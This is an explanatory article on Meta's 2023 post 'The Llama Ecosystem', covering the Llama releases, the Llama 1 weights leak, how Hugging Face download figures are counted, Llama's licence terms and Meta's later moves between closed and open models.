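# Meta's September 2023 post "The Llama Ecosystem: Past, Present, and Future"

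## What did the post say, and what had Meta released before it?

Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) is a short post on the company's AI blog about Llama, the family of large language models that Meta had begun to release seven months earlier. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The post appeared on 27 September 2023, during Connect, Meta's yearly conference for developers. Its authors are Joe Spisak, a product director, and Sergey Edunov, an engineering director who was also one of the Llama 2 paper's many authors. They describe how widely others had adopted Llama, how the project began, why Meta released the models and some of its plans.

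Meta used the title more than once that autumn. Spisak gave a lightning talk with that title at Connect, and Meta (2023) lists it in the conference programme among the sessions on "Innovating with Llama". The recording, Spisak's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023), is dated 5 October. He also gave a keynote of the same name at the 2023 PyTorch Conference, and its description in PyVideo's *Keynote* is close to the Connect one but also mentions Code Llama. So the post is probably best read as a written pitch to developers, which explains much of its tone.

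### The terms

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has seven billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, modify it and share it, and the maker has no practical way to take it back.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts their use or the training data are not public. The owner of a closed model withholds the weights and offers the model only through a website or programming interface, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Meta calls Llama "open source", a term that programmers define more strictly.

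Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and anyone with the weights can do it. A fine-tuned model published under a new name is a derivative of the original. Developers publish and download most of these models on the website Hugging Face, which is the source of the post's download figures.

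### Three releases and a leak

Spisak and Edunov assume that the reader knows about Meta's earlier releases. Meta had made three in six months, on increasingly permissive terms.

| Model | Release | Sizes at release | Training text | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens | Approved researchers only, non-commercial |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2 trillion tokens | Research and most commercial use |
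| Code Llama | 24 August 2023 | 7B, 13B, 34B | Llama 2's, plus 500 billion tokens, mostly code | Same licence as Llama 2 |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Meta restricted access to the first Llama model, though its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company was "publicly releasing" it. Meta licensed the model only for non-commercial research, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and decided case by case which academics, civil servants, civil society groups and industry laboratories would get the weights. Llama 1 was therefore not an open-weight model by the definition above.

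Meta's restrictions on access lasted a week. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets users download a file from one another, so no single site can take it down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also filed a request to add the torrent link to Meta's own code repository.

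Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy, in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The company also sent GitHub, the code-hosting site, a takedown request for a user's copy, and the head of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, with a model that was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

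US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal doubted that "leak" was the right word. In a letter of 6 June, reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) from Hawley's office, they argued that with so few protections Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. Their argument is fair, because a company that gives copies of a file to many outsiders is relying on every one of them not to share it.

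With Llama 2, Meta stopped vetting researchers. Meta (2023) announced on 18 July that the model, including its weights, would be free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as preferred partner. It also released Llama 2-Chat, a version fine-tuned for conversation. The technical paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), explains why the chat version mattered. Earlier open releases could match closed models such as GPT-3 before fine-tuning, but none was a suitable substitute for a finished product like ChatGPT, because companies fine-tuned those products heavily, at great cost and mostly without disclosing how. The team had also trained a 34B model but held it back because they lacked time to red-team it, which means deliberately trying to provoke unsafe behaviour.

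*Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Al-Dahle, 2023), a one-minute post from 28 July, had already celebrated the response to the model. It was something like an early version of the post Spisak and Edunov published in September.

Llama 2 was weak at programming, and Meta's *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023) announced a model meant to remedy this. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2's weights and trained on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them code. On HumanEval, a test of short Python problems, the largest Llama 2 solved 30.5% at the first attempt. A Code Llama one tenth the size, with extra training on Python, solved 38.4%, and the 34B version of that Python model solved 53.7%. Specialised training let a small model beat a much larger general one, which shows clearly why people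 care about having the weights.

Meta had not released the 34B Llama 2, but Rozière and colleagues built the 34B Code Llama on it, and Meta released that model five weeks after Llama 2's launch. The August abstract of *Code Llama* (2023) lists only the three sizes in the table. Meta added a 70B version on 29 January 2024, after the September post.

### The post, part by part

The post runs to roughly 1,140 words. Its opening, of about 90 words, gives the headline figure of 30 million downloads and compares Llama to PyTorch, Meta's widely used free software for building AI systems. The longest section, "Impact to Date", has about 355 words and consists mainly of five bullet points on cloud providers, startups, fine-tuned derivatives, developers' projects and hardware makers. It also includes that day's news that Amazon's cloud business had become the first partner to offer Llama 2 as a managed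 service, so that customers need not run the machines themselves.

Spisak and Edunov then describe how the project began. They write that Llama 1 came out of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, from a team "mainly focused on formal mathematics", meaning proofs written so that a computer can check them. At the same time, they say, the team saw what a relatively small model could do with "the right scaling laws and highly curated data".

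The Llama 1 paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), presents the work as a general language-modelling project. The team did no fine-tuning on mathematical data, and their largest model got 10.6% on MATH, a set of school-level problems. But six of the paper's fourteen authors were also among the eight on *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022), which describes a prover in which a language model suggests steps and a search procedure decides which of them to pursue. So the story holds up for a core of the Llama 1 team, though the other eight had no part in the earlier paper.

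The work on small models is better documented. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to split a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. For a 10B model they recommended 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. That split minimises the cost of training. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running the model afterwards, which a company pays every time somebody uses it, so they favoured training a small model for longer. They trained their 7B model on a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and it was still improving. Their 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. The 65B model, at about 21 tokens per parameter, stayed close to the earlier recommendation. For the smaller models, "the right scaling laws" therefore means deliberately departing from the best-known scaling law, that of Hoffmann and colleagues.

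"Highly curated" is a more generous description, because software carefully filtered most of the text but nobody chose it by hand. About 82% of the training mix was web text from two large public collections. Software filtered both by language and removed duplicates and low-quality pages. From the larger collection, it also removed pages that did not resemble those Wikipedia cites as references.

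The post's omission of the leak matters when Spisak and Edunov write that "within a matter of days" researchers at various academic institutions had tuned "much improved versions" of Llama 1 that could follow instructions. The best-known example came from Stanford on 13 March, seventeen days after the release and ten after the leak. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) presented a 7B Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating the examples cost less than $500, and the fine-tuning took three hours and less than $100 of computing. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The five student authors were the judges, so the test is limited evidence, but the improvement over Llama 1 is unsurprising because Meta's own team had tried brief instruction-tuning on the 65B model and raised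 its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.4% to 68.9%.

The sentence is accurate enough about universities. Meta meant to give academic researchers access, so none of this required a leak. Taori and colleagues kept to the rules, barring commercial use and asking Meta for guidance before releasing their weights.

The post's next line says that "the community" then took over and began to innovate in many directions, but under the February terms most of that community had no legitimate access to the weights. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which stores each weight in four bits so that the 7B model takes up only 4 gigabytes. Willison had it running on his laptop that night, as he describes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), and within days other people had it working, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi and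 a phone. Willison attributed the excitement to Llama and llama.cpp together, and noted that the weights were by then "in the wild".

A Google researcher gave the leak even more credit in an internal memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on SemiAnalysis that May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. According to the published text, the open-source community got its "first really capable foundation model" when Llama "was leaked to the public". That is one employee's opinion, and nobody seems to have counted how many early projects used leaked copies and how many used approved ones. But the leak probably played more than a small part.

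Spisak and Edunov write that they "wanted to make the technology available more broadly", and present Llama 2 as the way they did so. By then a leak had made the technology broadly available for four months against Meta's wishes, and Meta had tried to have at least one copy removed. Some of the creativity that they credit to openness therefore came from Meta's failure to keep the model restricted. In Meta's favour, it could have responded to the leak by locking up the next model, but it relaxed the licence instead. Willison had predicted that Llama would remain little more than a proof of concept unless Meta did this. It is unclear whether the leak pushed Meta towards that decision. When it announced Llama 2, Meta instead cited demand for Llama 1, which had drawn more than 100,000 access requests.

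The section "Why Did We Release Our Models?" is about 235 words long. It first states Meta's belief that state-of-the-art AI is "safer and better aligned when it's open and accessible to everyone", then describes what Meta gains in return from outside researchers, businesses and developers. The argument relies on PyTorch, which the full post mentions four times.

"The Path Forward", at about 175 words, has three priorities:

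- Multimodal models, which work with more than text.
- Safety and responsibility, where Meta promises "even greater emphasis", with new tools and partnerships, and with Llama as a means for the community to learn to build safely.
- Community, which means new ways for developers to show their work, contribute and tell their stories.

There are no dates or named products here, and no measure by which anyone could later tell whether Meta had delivered.

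The same part contains the post's only commitment on openness, that Meta "remains committed to an open approach for today's AI". Meta had already defended an open approach to "today's AI models" in July, to "today's AI" when it launched Code Llama in August, and to "today's AI models" again in the Connect programme. The repeated wording looks like settled company language, and it doesn't commit Meta to anything about later models.

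The closing part, "Want to Learn More About the Llama Family?", is about 90 words long and directs readers to the Llama 2 download, the Connect sessions and the Llama website. The Responsible Use Guide, Meta's safety advice to developers, appears only here, in the last item of the list, next to the Acceptable Use Policy. The post does not mention Purple Llama, Meta's project of open safety tools and tests, announced ten weeks later, on 7 December 2023. The closest it comes is the phrase "developing new tools" in the paragraph on safety, but Spisak and Edunov do not say which tools they meant.

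## What do the adoption figures measure?

Spisak and Edunov call the community's response to Llama "staggering" and support this with a handful of numbers. Meta didn't explain how it arrived at any of them, so readers have to infer from the wording what each one measures.

| Figure in the post | What it counts | Who could count it | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 million downloads, over 10 million of them in the last 30 days | Requests to Hugging Face for "Llama-based models" | Hugging Face | Which models Meta included, and how many people or companies made the requests |
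| More than 3,500 enterprise project starts | Llama 2 projects that customers began on Google Cloud and AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Google and Amazon | What qualifies as a project, and how many customers finished one |
| Over 7,000 derivatives | Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | Anyone, roughly, from the site's listings | How Meta identified them, and whether anyone used them |
| Over 7,000 GitHub projects | Code "built on or mentioning" Llama | Anyone, with GitHub's search | How many only mention it |
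| Tens of thousands of startups | Companies "using or evaluating" Llama 2 | Unclear | Nearly everything |

The GitHub and startup figures are close to meaningless because their criteria are so loose. A project that mentions Llama only to explain why it uses something else would qualify, and a startup could be "evaluating" Llama 2 if one engineer tried it for an afternoon. The cloud figure is more reliable, although starting a project takes little commitment. It leaves out Microsoft Azure, so the total across the big clouds was probably higher.

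Meta led with the download figure and kept updating it for the next year and a half. The download figure is also the only adoption figure with a published counting rule.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a marker file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default, this is config.json, a short text file that describes how the model is built. Counting every file in a model's folder would inflate the total, because the weights of a large model may fill a dozen files, and one person fetching them would look like a dozen downloads.

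Software that loads a model requests this file first. Each request counts as a download, whether it is a GET, which fetches the file, or a HEAD, which only fetches details about it, for example to check whether the user's local copy is current. The request counts even if the software never fetches the weights, or if it requested the same file an hour ago. Hugging Face is stricter about datasets, counting everything that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

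Suppose a company runs a Llama chatbot on 50 servers that share one copy of the weights. Each server restarts four times a day, and its software checks config.json each time. These checks add 200 downloads a day, or 6,000 a month, even though the company fetched the model only once. About 1,700 such companies would account for all 10 million downloads that Meta reported for the 30 days before the post.

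*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how automated downloads inflate the count. The automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small, outdated Meta model that hardly anyone otherwise uses. To measure real use more closely, the paper counts at most one download per user per day. This gives 2.2 billion downloads across nearly all of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025.

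The count can also be too low. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company that downloads a model once and copies it to its own machines adds one download, however heavily it uses the model, and that cloud services may do the same for all their customers. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites. No outsider can tell how far these errors cancel out. Hugging Face now sells request-by-request logs and figures on unique downloaders, but only to publishers on its most expensive plans and only for their own models.

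The rule that applied in September 2023 is harder to establish. In a December 2022 GitHub complaint, preserved in Lightrun's *hf_hub_download call does not increase the download counter*, a developer had downloaded his own model more than 100 times in a week and the counter still showed zero. A Hugging Face engineer proposed letting publishers configure which file counted, so the count already depended on particular files. Hugging Face had told jodiak in an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, that loading a model from code raised the counter, even when Hugging Face's own hosted service did the loading. A rule close to the present one was therefore probably in force when Meta took its figure, though the list of marker files may have differed.

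The GET and HEAD rule still applied in June 2026, according to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). The developer who started the thread had noticed that some all-time totals were shrinking. One model from Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 1.7 million downloads in five days, almost 9% of its total. Hugging Face called this a known issue.

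### Were downloads speeding up?

Ten million downloads in 30 days is about 333,000 a day. The other 20 million came over the 185 days between the first Llama release and late August, or about 108,000 a day. The average daily rate had roughly tripled.

But the average for the earlier 185 days combines two different periods. The restricted Llama 1 was the only model for almost five months, and Llama 2 was available for only the last 41 days. If more than about 13.7 million of the 20 million downloads came in those 41 days, downloads had already begun to slow by September. Meta gave no monthly breakdown, so the post doesn't show whether interest in Llama 2 was rising or falling after its launch.

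Four weeks later, on the earnings call of 25 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of "more than 30 million Llama downloads last month", according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (NASDAQ:META) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). The Stack (2023) took him to mean September alone, which would be three times what Spisak and Edunov reported for almost the same 30 days. He may have meant the running total, but Meta's next total fits a rate of 30 million a month fairly well.

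### Do Meta's later totals form one series?

Meta announced the next total, 100 million, on the day it launched Purple Llama, as reported in PYMNTS's *Meta Debuts Security Tools in Llama AI Model*. It published the following two in *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) and *The future of AI* (2024). Meta announced the billion in *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* and the last total at LlamaCon, its developer conference, as reported in Mezha's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion* (2025). The rates in the table are simple averages since the previous total, treating the March announcement as mid-month.

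| Date | Total | Stated scope | Implied downloads per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Over 30 million | Llama-based models, through Hugging Face | Meta's own figure: over 10 million |
| 7 December 2023 | Over 100 million | Llama models | 30 million |
| 29 August 2024 | Nearly 350 million | Llama models, on Hugging Face | 28 million |
| 19 December 2024 | Over 650 million | "Llama and its derivatives" | 80 million |
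| March 2025 | Over 1 billion | Llama | 120 million |
| 29 April 2025 | 1.2 billion | Llama models | 130 million |

The August 2024 announcement is the hardest to reconcile with the other figures. Meta reported more than 20 million downloads on Hugging Face in the preceding month. That is below the average of roughly 29 million per calendar month since September 2023, even though it covers the weeks just after the release of Llama 3.1, when one would expect a peak. The "10x growth" in the title is true of the running total, which would have kept growing even if interest had fallen. The monthly figure only doubled between the two announcements, from 10 million to 20 million.

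The download rate then appears to jump. In December 2024 Meta said that the total had doubled in three months, which is about 108 million a month, more than five times the August rate. That implies a September total of 325 million, slightly below the "nearly 350 million" of August, so at least one of the figures was rounded loosely. Some of the growth may be real, because Meta had released Llama 3.2 that autumn, with versions small enough for phones. Small models get far more downloads than large ones, partly because programmers use them in automated tests.

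The wording had also changed. The December total covered "Llama and its derivatives" and no longer named Hugging Face as the source. Meta may not have widened the count, because "Llama-based models" in the 2023 post could already have included derivatives. Mezha reported that Chris Cox, Meta's product chief, put downloads of derivatives at hundreds of thousands a month. If that figure is right, those downloads are far too few to explain a jump of 60 million or more, since they would have to be about a hundred times higher to account for it.

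In March 2025, Meta announced a billion downloads for Llama alone. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 leading open language models using historical data from Hugging Face, counted far fewer. Their total by the start of that month was 339 million for American, Chinese and European models together, including 177 million for all the American models on their list.

Lambert and Brand's count should be lower than Meta's, because it starts in November 2023, leaves out most derivatives and removes abnormal spikes from the older data. Even so, a year later it had reached only 476 million for Llama, less than half of what Meta had already claimed. Most of Meta's billion must therefore have come from derivatives, repackaged copies, other platforms or the spikes that Lambert and Brand filtered out. Meta gave no breakdown. The new wording of December 2024 can't explain the whole difference either,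 because Meta's August figure, which Meta said was for Hugging Face, was already about twice what Lambert and Brand counted for all American models six months later.

The six totals are better evidence that Meta wanted to report growth than of the growth rate. Llama was certainly popular, since hundreds of millions of requests require many real users. But dividing one total by another gives a number with no clear meaning.

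### Did the derivatives make Llama better?

Spisak and Edunov also write that the community's derivatives improved performance on common benchmarks by nearly 10% on average, and by up to 46% on "TruthQA". They presumably mean TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception or superstition. Models that have learned to imitate human writing tend to repeat these mistakes, and the test measures how often they avoid them.

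The percentages could be relative improvements or percentage-point gains. If a model goes from 40% right to 58.4%, it has improved by 46% relative to where it started, or by 18.4 percentage points. A gain of 46 points would take it to 86%. The phrasing suggests the relative reading, which is much less impressive, but Spisak and Edunov give no scores to check it against.

The post also doesn't name the models or the starting point behind its benchmark gains. "Up to 46%" is the best result among thousands of derivatives, and developers are more likely to publish scores they are proud of. If the comparison was with the raw Llama models, which had no training in answering questions, some improvement was almost guaranteed. Meta's brief instruction-tuning of Llama 1 had raised its MMLU score by nearly 9% in relative terms, so an average of "nearly 10%" is believable and not very surprising.

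The 46% improvement on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that any derivative had become more truthful in general. The test's questions and answers are public, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model could also score higher without learning any new facts, by picking up the pattern that the expected answer usually denies or qualifies a popular belief.

### Llama's share since then

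Meta had good grounds for calling Llama the leading open model family in August 2024. That month, Llama accounted for 44% of new derivatives among the models that Lambert and Brand track, its highest share ever. By February 2026, its share was 11% and Qwen's was 69%. Total downloads changed more slowly because they are cumulative. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads against 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million, about 46% of all the downloads Lambert and Brand track, and Llama had 476.0 million, about 23%.

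The steepest fall was on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Llama's recorded share of the open-model text produced there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied data only on each month's ten most-used open models, so Llama may still have had some users. Longpre and colleagues also distrust the service as a measure of adoption because it attracts people looking for models they can't easily get elsewhere.

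Qwen's download figures have the same weaknesses as Meta's. Six small Qwen models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, but considers the trend towards small models real.

Estimates of China's overall share of downloads vary with the method. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of America's 15.8%, while Hugging Face puts it at 41% for the year to March 2026. Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads and counted only models less than a year old. They also included image and speech models, and credited each download to whoever had uploaded that version, so more than half of downloads were credited to independent users and online groups.

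The most recent figures come from an August 2026 Hugging Face report. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), the report counted 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in the year so far, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for all of Meta's. Meta's total is about 30 million a month, roughly a quarter of the rate its own announcements implied for Llama in early 2025. Some of that gap must come from lost users and some from differences in counting, but the proportions are unknown.

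Alibaba's own headline figure of 3 billion downloads caused the same confusion as Zuckerberg's remark three years earlier. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported it as the total for the past six months, whereas CCPIT describes it as the all-time total across all platforms. CCPIT's description is easier to reconcile with the other counts.

Counts of derivatives are also unstable. Meta claimed 60,000 for Llama in August 2024 and 85,000 that December. Yet the August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research (2026), gives Qwen 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times Llama's number, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Llama can hardly have lost 50,000 derivatives, so the definitions must differ. The choice of definition can change the count greatly. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives under one definition and over 200,000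 under another. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so a large count can include many derivatives that almost nobody uses.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures adoption by which models researchers chose for their papers, without using Hugging Face's counters. Among papers that used a single model family, Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices, and all Chinese families, including Qwen, made up 60.5%. Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and every other open-weight family from outside China together made up the remaining 39.5%.

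## Why did Meta say it released Llama, and has it kept to that course?

Spisak and Edunov give one sentence to the claim that open AI is safer. Most of their section on why Meta released Llama is about what Meta gets in return.

Meta's argument was roughly that if people outside the company could get the weights of a capable model, some of them would improve it or build better tools for it. Because they would be working on Llama, the results would fit Meta's own models, and Meta could easily adopt them. Meta would therefore benefit from giving the weights away even if nobody bought anything. It expected to gain research, knowledge of how businesses use the models, and developer tools.

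### What Meta gets back

QLoRA is a good example of the research return. In May 2023 Tim Dettmers and three colleagues at the University of Washington published this method for fine-tuning large models on modest hardware. It compresses each weight to four bits, leaves the compressed weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers on top. The team used it to fine-tune the 65B Llama 1 on a single 48-gigabyte graphics chip, when ordinary fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 gigabytes of memory. Seventeen months later, Meta made compressed versions of Llama 3.2 for phones, some of them with a procedure it considered similar enough to call QLoRA too. (One of the four researchers, Luke Zettlemoyer, also worked at Meta, so this wasn't entirely a gift from outside.)

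The return from developers is the easiest to see. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists the programs that could run its newest open model on release day, including vLLM, which began at Berkeley, and Gerganov's llama.cpp. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a copy of the same model in llama.cpp's file format, made by a company that specialises in such conversions.

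The case for the commercial return is weaker. Spisak and Edunov mention that the delivery company DoorDash was experimenting with Llama 2. By August 2024 Meta had reported that DoorDash's engineers used Llama to answer questions from internal documents and to review code. Such information is useful to Meta, but when a company runs Llama on its own machines, Meta learns only what the company chooses to share. The owner of a closed model handles all requests itself and can study them as far as its privacy terms allow.

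Meta later found a more direct way to learn from customers. According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, Meta offers a version of one of its closed models at a substantially lower price in exchange for permission to train on the customer's inputs and outputs. Meta would have had less reason to offer that discount if open release had taught it enough about how people use its models.

A bigger problem is that Meta's rivals can get the same benefits. Anyone can use QLoRA, and vLLM and llama.cpp also run Qwen. So the argument only works if Meta gains more than its competitors do. That was plausible in 2023, when many developers wrote their tools for Llama first. Spisak and Edunov wanted Llama to be a "lingua franca", and Meta has an advantage if its model is the one developers commonly build on. That advantage is smaller now that developers publish far more derivatives of Qwen. Meta also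 doesn't need to keep releasing models to get these benefits, because it can use public tools and methods on a closed one.

### The missing premise

OpenAI could have made the same argument about GPT-4 in 2023, but it had a good reason to withhold the weights because customers were paying for access. Spisak and Edunov don't mention this difference. Zuckerberg did in his letter of 23 July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Releasing Llama therefore didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's, and he thought competition moved so fast that releasing any one model would give away little advantage.

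Meta did want some revenue from Llama, though. On its earnings call of 26 July 2023, eight days after the launch of Llama 2, Zuckerberg said that cloud companies reselling the model should give Meta part of the revenue. He didn't expect this to bring in much soon. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a newly unredacted filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. According to the authors' lawyers, Meta had agreements giving it a percentage of what Llama's hosts earned from the models' users. A month later TechCrunch reported from the same case that Meta had forecast 2025 revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion from generative AI products.

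Zuckerberg's sentence is consistent with these reports. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, so even $3 billion would have been less than 2% of that. The forecast also covered more than Llama. But the reports show that Meta treated Llama as a possible source of income from the start.

The premise that Meta doesn't sell access to its models stopped being true in July 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, reported that Meta would offer developers a paid tier as it looked for ways to make money from AI. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, noted that the model was the first in the Spark line with an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, releasing the weights of models it sells access to could now cost Meta money.

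### How far does the PyTorch comparison hold?

The argument from returns works better for PyTorch than for Llama. A programmer who fixes a fault in PyTorch can submit the fix to the project, and if the maintainers accept it, everyone, including Meta, gets it in the next version. Someone who fine-tunes Llama makes a separate copy, and Meta trained each main generation from scratch. Meta could learn from the 7,000 derivatives that Spisak and Edunov celebrate, but it couldn't merge them into Llama 3.

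Meta also gave up control of PyTorch. It published the code under a standard BSD-style open-source licence, which allows use for any purpose. In September 2022 it handed the project to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board. A business that builds on PyTorch therefore doesn't have to worry that Meta will change the terms or cancel the next version.

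Meta wrote Llama's licence and alone decided whether there would be another model. Developers who had taken the comparison with PyTorch seriously found out how much this mattered in April 2026, when Meta released its next major model as a closed model under a different name. PyTorch continued as before, and its *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) even covers tools for running and further training the open model that Meta released in October 2026.

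### Was Llama open source?

The Llama 2 community licence lets most people use, modify and share the model for free, including commercially. It has three important limits:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.
- Nobody may use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 2.
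- Every user must follow the Acceptable Use Policy, Meta's list of forbidden uses.

The first limit affected only a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple. Because Meta counts users at the time of release, a startup that later grows past 700 million can keep using that version. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* kept this release-date rule. The ban on using outputs affected many more people, since developers commonly train small models on text generated by larger ones. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and instead required anyone who distributed a model trained this way to begin its name with "Llama".

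The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, objected two days after Llama 2's launch. Its director, Stefano Maffulli, welcomed the wider access but wrote that the licence was not open source, because the definition forbids discrimination against particular users or fields of use. The licence excludes some users through the 700-million threshold and some fields of use through the use policy.

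In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which also asks for detailed information about the training data. In response, Meta told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions didn't capture the complexity of current models. Meta is partly right, because weights aren't source code and people can reasonably disagree about how much of the training data a developer should disclose. But its reply doesn't answer the original complaint that the licence excludes certain companies and uses, which has nothing to do with how complex the model is.

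Meta's exclusions also grew. The Llama 4 use policy, archived by ScanCode LicenseDB, grants individuals living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though they may still use products that others build with those models. Since all the Llama 4 models Meta released were multimodal, developers in the EU had no licence for any of them.

### What happened to the "open approach for today's AI"?

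| Date | Model | Access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights | Community licence: user threshold, use policy, no training other models on outputs |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Weights | Similar, but allows training on outputs |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights | Similar to Llama 3.1, but excludes developers in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid API |
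| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights | Muse Model License: separate deal for large hosts, use policy, label |

Meta's public commitment to open models was strongest in July 2024, when Zuckerberg published a letter alongside Llama 3.1. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was Meta's best model at the time. In the letter, he compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced expensive commercial ones, and wrote as though open models would win in the same way.

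A year later he was more guarded. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. Meta had just set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division for its most advanced models, after a disappointing response to Llama 4.

The division's first model was Muse Spark, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 and kept closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models". *Life After Llama* described it as a move away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Many developers were upset, and the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that a lot of people saw it as a loss because Meta was the company that had "made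 open weights mainstream".

Zuckerberg announced Meta's return to open models on 10 August 2026 in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that with the new division running, Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He thereby acknowledged that Meta had stopped, and he left it free to choose which models to release. The essay also gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them. That may restrain a risky release, but it doesn't oblige Meta to open a model that meets the criteria.

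Zuckerberg's case for openness had also become more about national rivalry. Spisak and Edunov didn't mention other countries in their 2023 post. Zuckerberg now argued that America and its allies should lead in open models, and he asked for looser rules on training data, but he opposed restricting foreign open models.

Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which has no user threshold, no list of forbidden uses and no limits on outputs. For this small model, Meta dropped every restriction the Open Source Initiative had complained about in 2023.

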